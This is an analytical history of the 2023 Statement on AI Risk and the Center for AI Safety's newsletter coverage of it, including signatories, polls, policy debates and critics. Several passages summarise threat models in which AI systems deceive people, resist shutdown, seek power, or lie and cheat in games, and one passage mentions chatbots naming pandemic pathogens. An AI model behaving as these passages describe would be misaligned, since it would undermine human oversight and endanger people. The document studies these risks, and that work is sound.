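# The AI Safety Newsletter and the Statement on AI Risk, May–June 2023

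## The statement of 30 May 2023, its signatories and its publisher

The Statement on AI Risk is a single sentence about the danger that artificial intelligence could wipe out humanity. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco, released it on 30 May 2023 with several hundred signatories. They included some of the scientists who founded modern AI and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the companies then building the most capable systems. CAIS also publishes the *AI Safety Newsletter*, so the newsletter's coverage of the statement a week later was about its own publisher's campaign.

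Extinction risk here means the possibility that advanced AI leads to the death of every human. People in the field often use the broader term "existential risk", which also covers futures where humans survive but permanently lose control, or where civilisation collapses. Present harms are the damage AI systems already do, such as biased decisions, misinformation, misuse of data and exploited labour. The AI ethics community is the loose group of researchers and advocates who work mainly on those harms, on fairness and accountability, and on the power of the companies that sell AI.

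### CAIS and its newsletter

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) gives the organisation's mission as reducing "societal-scale risk from AI" through research, advocacy and field-building (bringing more people into the work). The center's executive director, Dan Hendrycks, signed the statement as an AI researcher.

The newsletter was seven weeks old when the statement came out. *AI Safety Newsletter* (Center for AI Safety, 2023), the series page on the Effective Altruism Forum, dates the first issue to 10 April 2023. A new issue appeared every Tuesday from 18 April to 6 June. The Forum is a discussion site for effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members rank AI risk among the most important causes. CAIS published the newsletter on its own site and reposted most issues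 on the Forum. The series page lists four authors for the second issue, under the user names Oliver Z, Dan H (presumably Hendrycks), Akash and aogara. From the fourth issue onward, CAIS's own account posted the newsletter on the Forum.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) aimed the newsletter at non-specialists. *AI Safety Newsletter #9*, which presented the statement, opens with "No technical background required" and refers specialists to a separate bulletin on technical research. The *List of AI safety newsletters and other resources* adds that an audio version was available through the Forum reposts. Forum votes suggest that its readers were a small part of the newsletter's audience. Issue 9 received 12 points there, while the post announcing the statement, which CAIS published at 9:06 UTC on 30 May, received 427. The newsletter was weekly at first, but the Center for AI Safety (2026) published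 issue 71 in April 2026, three years after the first issue, an average of less than half the original pace.

### The spring of 2023

People were already debating the dangers of AI intensely when CAIS released its one-sentence statement. In March the Future of Life Institute, another AI nonprofit, had published an open letter, the "pause letter", asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for six months. More than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders signed it, according to Goudarzi (2023) in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. In May Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies current AI, left Google to speak more freely about the technology's dangers. The same month Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked a Senate subcommittee for government regulation. The New York Times article *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders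 Warn* (Roose, 2023) quotes him as telling the senators, "I think if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong."

Altman had also met President Biden that month, together with Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. So heads of laboratories were already talking about danger in public, at least in general terms. Researchers were slower to do so. David Krueger, a computer scientist then at the University of Cambridge, complained about this in an April magazine comment, *Facing ai extinction* (Krueger, 2023), asking why more experts were not weighing in when AI abilities were growing so fast.

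### Twenty-two words

The full text of the statement is "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..."

The statement is a claim about priorities. It places reducing one risk alongside reducing two others, and leaves open whether the three are equally likely or equally bad. It gives no date or probability, so someone could sign it in good conscience whether they put the chance of extinction at one in a thousand or one in two. It gives no mechanism, so a reader cannot tell whether the signatories had in mind a system that escapes control, a terrorist with an AI-designed virus, or something else. It also proposes no remedy, and DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* pointed out that it names nobody who should be responsible for one.

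At least one signatory did not expect AI to cause extinction. Bruce Schneier, a security specialist who lectures at Harvard, wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, two days after the release, that the headlines had surprised him. He said he had read the statement as a comparison that grouped AI with pandemics and nuclear weapons, and that AI deserves about as much effort as future pandemics get, which he called "a really low bar". He conceded that he should have looked harder at the word "extinction" and should learn not to sign group statements. His name was still on the list in October 2024. One case cannot show how many others read the text as he did, but it does mean that readers cannot treat the number of signatures as the number of experts who think extinction is a real possibility.

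The signatories also differed widely on policy. Altman wanted government licences for the makers of the largest models and an international agency like the one that oversees nuclear energy. Krueger, in a commentary for Fortune (2026), called for a global shutdown of advanced AI development. Both men could support the statement because it doesn't address anything they would have disagreed about.

CAIS went further in its press release than its signatories had. The headline put the risk of extinction from AI "on Scale with Nuclear War", which compares the dangers themselves, whereas the statement compares only the priority they deserve. In the text, CAIS described the coalition as "establishing" extinction risk as one of the world's most important problems. A list of names can establish that many eminent people hold a view, but not that they are right. To support the view itself, CAIS offered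 only an analogy with the early atomic scientists and a poll in which 61 percent of Americans thought AI threatened humanity's future.

Hendrycks said in interviews much of what the sentence leaves out. Vincent's *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI* reports that he told the Australian broadcaster ABC that AI "poses serious risks of human extinction" and that the public deserved to know the stakes. In KSL's *Artificial intelligence raises risk of extinction, experts say in new warning*, he granted that the chatbots of the day posed no such danger and said the point was to act before such a danger arose. He emailed CBS a list of possible mechanisms, from which Bova cited bioweapons deadlier than natural pandemics, global misinformation, and a dependence on AI so deep that switching it off would no longer be simple. These are the organiser's views, and the other signatories did not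 have to share them.

### Why one sentence

The idea came from Krueger, who told a committee of the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026, "I initiated a statement." He had by then moved to the University of Montreal. The newsletter credited the writing to CAIS and did not mention him. Both accounts can be true if Krueger proposed the project and CAIS drafted the text and ran the campaign. That would also fit KSL's description of him as an academic who "helped push for the letter".

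Hendrycks told Roose that the statement was a single sentence because the people he hoped to bring together disagreed about which dangers were most likely and about what to do. Any list of policies would have lost him signatories. He did not want to present "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions", because that "dilutes the message". Leaving out detail made the statement easier to sign, but it also gave governments less to act on.

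The short preface to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* has two aims, the first of which is to make concern about the most severe risks easier to voice. It says that experts, journalists and the public were already discussing many "important and urgent risks from AI", but that people still found it hard to speak about the most severe ones. Krueger's testimony to the Canadian committee may help explain why. He said that extinction was a taboo subject for most of his career, and that researchers feared for their jobs if they raised it. In 2023 he had told KSL about a milder deterrent, which was that scientists did not want to look as if they believed in AI "consciousness or AI doing something magic". He thought this worry was misplaced because, in his view, a system can be a threat without being self-aware or forming its own goals.

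The second aim is to create "common knowledge", a term from philosophy and game theory. A group has common knowledge of something when each member knows it, knows that the others know it, knows that they know that, and so on. Private conversations don't create this in a group. Two colleagues may both worry about extinction for years, each assuming that the other would laugh. If both names then appear on a public list, each learns that the other is worried too, and knows that the other has seen the list. Hendrycks had this sort of situation in mind when he called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their concerns only in private. He told Roose that even people in the field wrongly believed there were only "a handful of doomers".

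Connor Leahy, a signatory who ran the London company Conjecture, overstated the case when he told Vincent that the statement made it common knowledge "that the threats from AI are real". The list could make it common knowledge only that the people on it took the threat seriously. It cannot show how common their opinion was in the field, because it does not include how many people CAIS approached or how many declined.

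### Who signed, and who did not

CAIS first showed the text to a few well-known scientists, including Hinton. Roose reported that it then spread to several of the major laboratories, where some staff also signed. CAIS confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, a sensible precaution because the statement's weight depended entirely on who had signed it.

Roose and Goudarzi both counted more than 350 signatories on 30 May. A copy of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* (2023) archived on 31 May lists about 375, divided into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures". Altman is in the second group.

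Hinton and Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal head the list. They had shared a Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for their work on neural networks, and the press release describes them as the two most cited computer scientists. It lists a third Turing Award winner, Martin Hellman, who won his for cryptography. Several signatories had written standard textbooks. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig wrote the one on AI, Bengio and Ian Goodfellow helped write the one on deep learning, and Andrew Barto co-wrote the one on reinforcement learning, the training of systems by reward.

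The signatories from the companies included Altman, Hassabis, Amodei and many of their senior colleagues, such as Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. Microsoft's chief technology officer and chief scientific officer also signed. More than thirty people on the archived list worked at Google DeepMind. Most of the signatories were academics, although headlines focused on the executives and critics focused on the executives' motives.

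The Chinese signatories included Ya-Qin Zhang and Xianyuan Zhan of Tsinghua University and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. CAIS had also recruited people with experience of nuclear war and pandemics, the risks the statement names alongside AI. Angela Kane had been the United Nations' High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, and Stephen Luby is a professor of infectious diseases at Stanford. The statement does not mention climate change, but the climate scientist Alan Robock signed it, as did Bill McKibben, who wrote one of the early popular books on global warming. McKibben told KSL that after the world failed to heed the first climate warnings, it seemed smart to think AI through in time.

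Meta was the most conspicuous absence from the list of signatories. CAIS noted in its own press release that the company's leaders had not signed. Yann LeCun, who led Meta's AI research and had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. CIO Dive found no signatories from Amazon or from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download.

### The pause letter beside the statement

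The pause letter, published two months before the statement, was much longer. It called on laboratories to stop training beyond a stated level for a stated time. It also laid blame, describing "an out-of-control race to develop and deploy ever more powerful digital minds". The statement does not blame anyone or ask anyone in particular to act.

The two documents therefore drew different signatories. Elon Musk was the best-known signatory of the pause letter, which few people from the leading laboratories signed. According to KSL, leaders at OpenAI, Microsoft and Google did not sign it and rejected the voluntary halt. Executives from all three companies signed the statement. The list of 31 May does not include Musk, but it does include Anthony Aguirre, who directed the institute behind the pause letter.

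The contrast supports Hendrycks's theory that specific demands shrink a coalition. But it is equally consistent with the companies being glad to endorse a warning that required nothing of them, and the two lists alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

### Names added after the release

Signing stayed open after 30 May. Anyone can submit a name through a form on the page, and CAIS sends a verification email before adding it. Accounts of the statement often mix the later names with the original ones, and the archived copy helps distinguish them. It does not include Bill Gates, the congressman Ted Lieu, the philosopher Peter Singer, the futurist Ray Kurzweil or Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. By October 2024, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* included all five in a much longer list.

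Other additions were a former prime minister of Nepal, a former chairman of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, researchers at the Chinese companies SenseTime and ByteDance, and two co-founders of xAI, which Musk launched in July 2023. Two Meta employees, a research scientist and a director of marketing science, had also signed by then, but LeCun had not.

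## What the newsletter told its readers, issue by issue

CAIS published five issues of the newsletter between 30 May and 27 June 2023. Only issue 9 covers the statement, but the others discuss questions that the one-sentence statement leaves open, mainly how an AI could cause a catastrophe and what governments might do about it.

### Issue 8: how an AI could go rogue

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #8* came out on 30 May, the day the statement was released, but does not mention it. CAIS may have finished the issue before then. The lead story summarises an argument by Yoshua Bengio, one of the two scientists who head the list of signatories, about how an AI could come to act against human interests. Bengio uses the term "rogue AI" for a system that acts on its own and could do catastrophic harm to a large part of humanity.

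The newsletter's heading promises four steps, but the argument has three:

1. Machines could match human abilities and then surpass them. In principle a machine can do anything a brain does, and it has advantages that a brain lacks. It can run as many copies at once, and it can read more than any person could in a lifetime.
2. Developers can turn such machines into agents, systems that take actions in pursuit of a goal. People already had GPT-4 playing Minecraft and browsing the internet.
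3. A superintelligent agent could have goals that conflict with human values, and could then behave in catastrophically harmful ways.

*How Rogue AIs may Arise*, by Bengio, states its assumptions more explicitly. One hypothesis is that brains are biological machines, so other machines could also have human-level intelligence. Bengio reports a scientific consensus on this, and notes that anyone who rejects it must either believe in a supernatural ingredient or deny that intelligence comes down to computation. His other hypothesis is that a computer with human-level learning would surpass humans, partly because its copies could pool what each of them learns. He concedes that nobody may ever build a rogue AI and that a misaligned system might do no harm, but he replies that researchers do not yet know how to align such systems well enough, and that a large gap in power could magnify even a slight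 misalignment. He argues that a harmful rogue AI is possible but does not estimate its probability.

Issue 8 lists four reasons to expect a conflict of goals. The simplest is that somebody could deliberately give an AI a harmful goal. Bengio thinks that once a recipe for a rogue AI is widely available, one or a few genocidal people would be enough for this to happen.

Another reason is that goals are hard to specify. Developers train systems on things they can measure, but much of what people value is hard to measure. A company that trains its app to keep people scrolling may get addicted users. Bengio compares this with society telling corporations to maximise profit within the law, only for them to find loopholes, or pollute and pay the fine.

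Even a well-chosen goal can lead to harmful subgoals. Money, influence and computing power help with almost any task, so an AI might seek them without being asked. In Bengio's most extreme example, an AI turns most of the planet into computing equipment to pursue a goal humans gave it.

Bengio's last reason is evolutionary pressure. AIs that are good at spreading themselves will become more numerous, which favours selfish ones. He cites a paper by Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, but issue 8 did not mention the citation. A week later, issue 9 made the same argument and linked to Hendrycks's paper, so anyone who read both issues could easily have counted one source as two.

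Under the Center for AI Safety's repost on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader objected that a rogue AI would face a humanity with strong AI systems of its own, and that Bengio needed to explain why the rogue would beat those as well. One reply was that AI might improve so fast that the rogue would arrive before the defenders. Another was that a defending AI has to be safe, which may make it slower to build and weaker than a rogue without that constraint. Both replies are plausible, but each adds an assumption to Bengio's argument, which issue 8 presents as complete.

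CAIS also softened Bengio's position somewhat. It reported that he wants AI development to slow down and prefers systems that answer questions without acting in the world. It omitted his opening acknowledgement of "profound disagreements among AI scientists" about loss of control, his call to ban autonomous systems more powerful than GPT-4, and his much larger programme of social reform, which includes reducing inequality and abolishing war.

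The issue also covered a Google DeepMind paper, which proposed that developers test models for extreme risks. They would check whether someone could use a model to do great harm, for instance to manipulate people or build weapons, and whether the model might do harm unprompted, by deceiving people or resisting being switched off. Developers would predict which dangerous abilities a training run might produce, test for them during training, and release the model gradually if the tests went well. The issue also advertised ten OpenAI grants of $100,000 each for ways to give the public a say in how AI systems behave.

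### Issue 9 on the statement

Newsletter readers first heard of the statement in Issue 9, on 6 June. The Center for AI Safety disclosed that it had written the text. Most of what it reported holds up, but the poll and the impression that governments were reacting are weaker.

Much of the story comes from the press release that the Center for AI Safety had sent out a week earlier. The story repeats, nearly word for word, the release's sentence about a "historic coalition" of AI experts, philosophers, physicists and others, and its claim about the poll. The release is more informative because it names more than a dozen signatories. The newsletter's story names none, so subscribers could not learn from it that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed.

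The issue's other two stories draw on Geoffrey Hinton, the AI researcher Katja Grace, the philosopher David Chalmers and Jan Leike of OpenAI. All four signed the statement, but CAIS did not mention this, so they look like independent support for the statement's concerns.

The coalition was as broad as CAIS claimed, but issue 9 gives no hint that its members disagreed about the dangers and the remedies.

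CAIS wrote that the signatories came from more than two dozen countries, and named eight. The 2024 copy of the list on its site supports this, with several signatories from Chinese and South Korean universities and at least one each from the Russian Association of Artificial Intelligence, the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, the Institute of Business Management in Karachi, the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, De La Salle University in the Philippines and Keio University in Japan. That copy does not establish that all of them had signed by 6 June. CAIS's phrase "well represented" is generous, because the list leans heavily towards the United States, Britain and Canada.

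CAIS's claim that 61 percent of Americans believe AI "threatens humanity's future" follows the headline of Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, say 61% of Americans* (2023). Both leave out the "could" in the story itself, which reported that 61 percent thought AI *could* threaten civilisation, while 22 percent disagreed and 17 percent were unsure. Ipsos had polled 4,415 people online for Reuters. In Ipsos's own summary, included in AI Impacts' running catalogue of such polls, *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), the 61 percent believe that AI's uncontrollable effects "could be so harmful that it would risk humankind's future".

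CAIS also took the poll as a sign of "growing public sentiment", but a single poll cannot show growth. Answers about AI risk also vary a lot with the wording of the question. AI Impacts lists a March 2023 survey by Public First that asked about seven dangers over the next fifty years. AI ranked last as a risk to civilisation, with 28 percent seeing a real risk of a breakdown. In the days before issue 9, two other pollsters asked Americans about the statement's exact wording. Rethink Priorities found 59 percent agreeing and 26 percent disagreeing, and YouGov found 55 and 18. These results are better evidence of public support for the statement than the figure CAIS used. But 68 percent in the same Rethink Priorities survey worried about AI's effects only a little or not at all, so many people who agreed with the statement were not very worried.

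CAIS reported that the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had retweeted the statement and written that the government was "looking very carefully at this". STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI* confirms both. CAIS added that Sunak had stressed the need for guardrails to AI companies at a meeting "last week". The UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023) dates the meeting to 24 May, almost two weeks before issue 9 and six days before the statement. CAIS may have copied the phrase "last week" from something Sunak wrote when it was still correct.

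Sunak met the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, all of whom signed the statement, on 24 May. The Independent reported that they discussed risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats", so Sunak had talked about the subject with three of the signatories before there was a statement to retweet. His policy had not changed. The government had promised a "pro-innovation" approach in March, and *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI* (Hayward, 2023) described it on 31 May as "keenly light touch".

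The American example has the same problem. CAIS wrote that Karine Jean-Pierre, the White House press secretary, had laughed at the idea of extinction risk a few months earlier, and that the administration was now "striking a different tune". Its evidence for the change was a new research plan that called for work on the "existential risk associated with the development of artificial general intelligence", meaning AI that can do most of what humans can. But CAIS had already linked to both the plan and Sunak's meeting in issue 8, so neither could have been a response to the statement. Jean-Pierre's laugh is also weak evidence of what the administration used to think. CAIS never claimed that the statement had caused either event, but readers could easily draw that conclusion from a story about the statement.

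The newsletter's one sentence about the press lists the New York Times, CNN, Fox News, Bloomberg News and the BBC among the outlets that covered the statement. It does not mention what any of them reported, or that anybody had objected.

### Issue 9 on competition and human-level AI

The issue's second story is about why companies might build dangerous systems even if nobody wants a disaster. It starts with collective action problems, in which each person acts in their own interest and everyone ends up worse off. In overfishing, one of the Center for AI Safety's examples, a captain who stops fishing loses income and saves very few fish, so everyone keeps fishing until the fish are gone.

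CAIS then borrowed an analogy from Grace to argue that AI should not be an arms race. In the analogy, a crowd stands on a frozen lake with treasure on the far shore. Anyone who sprints for it may crack the ice and drown, so even a selfish person should walk. CAIS argued that AI companies should likewise slow down for their own sake, because they would suffer from an AI disaster too.

The ice analogy works if holding back makes a company safer. But if one company's AI could kill everyone, holding back does not protect a company from its rivals, and the situation is much closer to overfishing. Issue 9 does not address this and only expresses regret that companies ignored the logic, citing Microsoft's chief executive, who celebrated an AI race while the company's Bing chatbot was threatening users. In issue 11, the Center for AI Safety acknowledged that any one actor would find it difficult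 to stop the race, and called for democratic control instead.

The other half of the story is Hendrycks's argument that natural selection favours AIs over humans. It relies on the biologist Richard Lewontin, who proposed that natural selection operates wherever three conditions hold:

- the members of a population differ from one another;
- each generation passes its characteristics on to the next;
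- the fittest variants spread more than the others.

Natural selection can act on things that aren't alive. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) gave the example of the algorithms that choose what people see on social media. Companies tried many versions, kept the ones that held users' attention and built the next versions from those, so the algorithms became more addictive. CAIS expects the same process to favour AIs that replace workers, and eventually AIs that protect themselves and seek power.

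The social media example fits the three conditions well. The step from there to power-seeking is much weaker, because for now people do the selecting. Humans also bred dogs, and most dogs are friendlier than wolves. For the argument to work, either buyers have to keep choosing systems that need less supervision, or AIs have to start spreading without anyone choosing them. CAIS gave a reason to expect the first, that companies save money by automating work, but asserted the second with little support.

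The third story is about when AI will reach human level, and draws on a report by the research group Epoch AI. It first describes how technology barely changed for 100,000 years, moved faster after the invention of farming, and faster again after the Industrial Revolution. The economist Robin Hanson suggests that intelligent machines could bring another acceleration.

CAIS then compared AI models with the brain on computation and number of connections. At the newsletter's figure of roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, a brain performs about 10²⁴ operations in thirty years, or about 10⁹ seconds. Google used about the same number to train PaLM, its largest language model. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, which CAIS put at about 1,000 times the number of connections in the largest AI models. That implies the models have about 100 billion connections, or parameters. CAIS wrote "hundreds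 of millions" in the same paragraph but almost certainly meant hundreds of billions, since the brain would otherwise have at least 100,000 times as many connections as the models.

The comparison is rough even with the slip corrected. Bengio points out that evolution has given brains useful structure that AI systems lack, so thirty years of thinking is only part of what went into an adult mind. CAIS cautioned that reaching the brain's size would not guarantee any new abilities.

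The newsletter took its forecast from OpenAI, which thought it "conceivable" that AI would surpass experts in most fields within ten years. As an example of AI speeding up its own development, CAIS cited a study in which programmers finished tasks 55 percent faster with GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as they type. Writing code is only part of research, though, so speeding up coding by that much would speed up research by less.

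### Issues 10 to 12: from warnings to policy

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS)'s *AI Safety Newsletter #10*, on 13 June, reported that Britain would host the first major global summit on AI, where governments, companies and researchers would try to agree on safety measures. This was the newsletter's first British news that clearly came after the statement. CAIS treated the summit as proof that Britain was racing ahead and claimed no credit for it. The timing alone does not show whether the statement helped.

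The issue also gave the funding for a British taskforce on large AI models as "$100M", which is the wrong currency. The UK government's *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023) gives it as £100m. In that speech, on 26 October, Sunak announced an AI Safety Institute to test new models. His government took the warnings seriously enough to spend money on them but was still reluctant to regulate, and Sunak asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand.

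Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had written to Meta about a language model that leaked online a week after the company offered it to selected researchers. They complained of "seemingly minimal" safeguards.

Issue 10's lead story was about bioterrorism. Students at MIT spent an hour asking chatbots how to start a pandemic, and the chatbots named four candidate pathogens and described ways of obtaining them. The Center for AI Safety wrote that models could give non-experts "detailed instructions", but added a few paragraphs later that they could not yet give the full set. In issue 11, it left out this qualification and made a stronger claim than the researchers had, telling readers that ChatGPT "can already provide detailed instructions" for making such a pathogen, "as we wrote last week".

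Issue 11 was mostly a summary of a paper by three CAIS researchers. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, give the account of mechanisms that the statement lacks. They sort the dangers by cause:

| Source of risk | What goes wrong | Some of the proposed remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | People use AI to make weapons, spread propaganda or carry out mass surveillance | Better biosecurity, restricted access to the most dangerous models, legal liability for developers |
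| AI race | Companies and armies deploy unsafe systems for fear of falling behind | Safety regulation, international coordination, public control of general-purpose AI |
| Organisational risks | Developers have accidents, or leak or lose a dangerous model | Audits, several layers of defence, strong information security |
| Rogue AIs | Systems pursue flawed goals, deceive people or seek power | Research on how to control AI |

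On biological weapons, in the first of these categories, the paper cites an estimate that 30,000 people have the skills and equipment to make a new pathogen. It argues that the chance of an engineered pandemic rises in proportion to that number, so the danger would be a hundred times greater if AI assistants gave the same skills to a hundred times as many people. This holds only if the newcomers are as likely as trained scientists to want a pandemic and to succeed at the laboratory work.

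Hendrycks and colleagues do not estimate how likely any of the dangers is. They note that some are more likely than others, that some could not occur together, and that AI systems in 2023 were not advanced enough to pose all of them. They defend the approach as ordinary risk management, which means considering what could go wrong before it does. That is a good reason to catalogue the dangers, but a government cannot learn from a catalogue how AI should rank against pandemics or nuclear war, which was the subject of the statement.

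The newsletter's policy proposals are milder than the paper's. The Center for AI Safety listed eight remedies, including legal liability, audits and gradual release, but it replaced public control of general-purpose AI, the most radical proposal in the paper's summary, with a line about governing AI "proactively". It introduced the subject with another poll, in which 42 percent of chief executives at a Yale summit agreed that AI could destroy humanity in five to ten years.

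The Center for AI Safety (CAIS)'s *AI Safety Newsletter #12*, on 27 June, reviewed the responses to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an American agency that had asked the public how to hold AI developers to account. More than 1,400 people and organisations had replied. The newsletter told readers that CAIS was one of them and that it supported licensing the few companies that train the most advanced models. Before training such a model, a company might have to secure its systems against theft and plan for accidents. Afterwards, it might have to demonstrate that the model was safe, as drug makers do with new medicines. CAIS expected licensing to have little effect on startups and open-source developers.

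This put CAIS on Sam Altman's side of an argument that the statement had avoided. But the same issue also reported that his company, OpenAI, had successfully lobbied the European Union to keep GPT-4 out of the "high-risk" category in its AI law.

The issue's links included a short item on Britain's appointment of Ian Hogarth to chair the AI taskforce. Hogarth is on the Center for AI Safety's signatory list as co-author of an annual report called *State of AI*. The list does not mention the taskforce, so he had probably signed before he got the job. His appointment is a stronger link between the signatories and government policy than Sunak's retweet, but the newsletter did not point out the connection.

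Issue 12 ended with an argument against the instrumental convergence thesis, a favourite claim of the newsletter's own side, which is unusual for an advocacy group. The thesis holds that an intelligent agent with almost any goal has reason to seek power and preserve itself, because both would help it achieve that goal. Bengio's point about subgoals in issue 8 relies on a version of it. A draft paper from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) argued that the usefulness of power is not enough reason to seek it, because doing so takes time and effort, may fail, and may be something the agent dislikes. Many people's plans would go better if they were all-powerful, but few spend their lives trying to be. According to CAIS, the draft proved mathematically that we have no reason to expect an agent with randomly chosen desires to seek power.

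CAIS pointed out, however, that developers do not choose an AI's goals at random. Agents trained to score highly in text-based games often lie, cheat and steal. Under the draft's argument, the worry about real systems therefore remains, but it rests on evidence rather than logic, because researchers have to find out what goals a system learns in training. CAIS did not tell readers that this also weakened the case it had presented to them on 30 May.

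## Press coverage, the critics and the reply from CAIS

The Center for AI Safety put scientists first in its press release, crediting the warning to "Top AI Scientists" in the headline and naming Hinton and Bengio ahead of Altman and Hassabis in the text. Most journalists reversed the order. Roose began his New York Times report with "a group of industry leaders" and named three chief executives before any researcher. The BBC's *Artificial intelligence could lead to extinction, experts warn* mentioned the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind in its first sentence. Matt O'Brien of the Associated Press opened with "scientists and tech industry leaders" but named Altman before Hinton.

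| Outlet | First signatory named | Room for critics | Did it note that the statement proposed no remedy? | Reply from CAIS to critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times (Roose) | Altman | One paragraph on unnamed sceptics | Indirectly, by quoting Hendrycks on why he avoided a list of interventions | No |
| BBC | Altman | Three named critics | No | Yes |
| Associated Press (O'Brien) | Altman | One sentence on unnamed critics | Yes | Yes |
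| Deutsche Welle (DW) | Hinton | None | Yes | No |
| Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (Goudarzi) | Altman | Most of the article, which is sceptical itself | No | No |

The BBC gave named critics the most space. It reported "dozens" of signatories when there were more than 350. DW was the only one of the five outlets to draw on the newsletter. It summarised issue 8 at length, including Bengio's account of how an AI might go rogue, but quoted no critics.

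### The distraction argument

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, had told the BBC before CAIS released the statement that current AI was "nowhere near capable enough for these risks to materialise", and that talk of them had drawn attention from "the near-term harms of AI". The BBC reused his remarks in its coverage of the statement.

He gave a fuller version on 30 May, the day of the release, in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023). The article argues that a global priority has to be urgent as well as important, and presents the signatories with a dilemma. If they think that existing systems or their immediate successors could kill everyone, the executives among them should shut down their data centres and hand everything over to governments. If they think the danger depends on a scientific advance that nobody can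 foresee, harms already under way should come first. The dilemma leaves out a middle position, roughly Hendrycks's, that the danger may be years away but preparing for it may also take years.

In a 30 May tweet quoted by Goudarzi, Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, accused "AI bros" of screaming "Look a monster!" to distract people from data theft, energy use, bias and the pollution of the information ecosystem. The same day, the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), founded by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, reissued its response to the pause letter. Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* quotes DAIR's claim that "the harms from so-called AI are real and present" and its call for rules on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour.

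In June the scientific journal *Nature* joined the critics. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) quotes its editorial as telling people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today" and calling accounts of existential risk "fearmongering narratives".

Bender charges that the distraction is deliberate, while Narayanan claims only that it happens, an empirical claim that researchers later tested. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, written after the statement, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues describe how it could happen without anyone intending it. Governments pass a limited number of laws each year, and academics can think about only so many problems. People also take cues from one another about what deserves attention, so a prominent warning can shift a whole debate towards its subject.

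In reply, Hendrycks told O'Brien that there was no reason society couldn't manage the "urgent, ongoing harms" of AI while starting on "potential catastrophes around the corner". He told Popular Science that it would be reckless either to prioritise present harms exclusively or to ignore them. This wasn't a new position adopted under pressure, since CAIS had called it "crucial" to address existing harms in its press release. But Richards and colleagues were worried about what institutions with limited capacity would do after hearing the warning, and had not accused anyone of wanting to neglect present harms. Hendrycks's answer shows only that institutions could address both kinds of harm, not that they would.

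### Shared solutions

The Center for AI Safety gave a better reply in Issue 9, telling subscribers that "different AI risks share common solutions". If so, a law against present harms could also reduce the danger of extinction. *Existing Policy Proposals Targeting Present and Future Harms*, a one-page post the Center published the day before, on 5 June, gives the details and endorses three policies.

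The first is legal liability, which CAIS took from *Five considerations to guide the regulation of "General Purpose AI"* (Gebru, Hanna, Kak and colleagues, 2023), a policy brief on the European Union's planned AI Act published in April. Under one draft of the Act, the developer of a general-purpose model could avoid obligations by excluding high-risk uses in the instructions. Gebru and colleagues objected that such a disclaimer would leave smaller companies liable for flaws they could neither inspect nor fix. CAIS added that liability would help people harmed by misinformation or bias get redress and give developers a reason to treat safety as more than an afterthought.

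The incentive from liability is weakest for the worst disasters. Once damages are large enough to bankrupt a company, a larger catastrophe adds no further penalty, and after an extinction nobody would be left to sue. Liability therefore helps prevent extinction only to the extent that precautions against ordinary harms also prevent extreme ones.

The second policy is to scrutinise models throughout development, as well as when a company puts them to use. Gebru and colleagues point out that a model can absorb prejudice or memorise medical records during training, and that a business building an app on it cannot undo this. The Center for AI Safety agreed that rules on training data could reduce bias and protect copyright holders, and thought they could also help with the problem of badly specified goals. It welcomed the prospect that the rules would slow "the dangerous pace of AI capabilities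 research", an aim that does not appear in the brief.

The third is human oversight, which lets a person correct an AI's biased decision or switch off a hazardous system before it does damage. This works only if the person notices in time and the system doesn't resist, which Bengio's argument in issue 8 gives reason to doubt. The Act would also have required oversight only for systems in its "high-risk" category, and the Center for AI Safety reported in issue 11 that OpenAI was lobbying to keep ChatGPT out of that category.

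CAIS misattributed the third policy in issue 9. It quoted the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the social effects of AI, as wanting humans to be able to "intercede in order to override a decision". That line is not in the brief, and none of the five points in the institute's own summary concerns human oversight. In its post of 5 June, CAIS had credited the same words to the EU's proposed AI Act. The Act as adopted supports that attribution at least in substance. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, people must be able to monitor, interpret and override high-risk systems. As a result of the error, both of issue 9's examples looked like AI Now proposals, when only the one on liability was.

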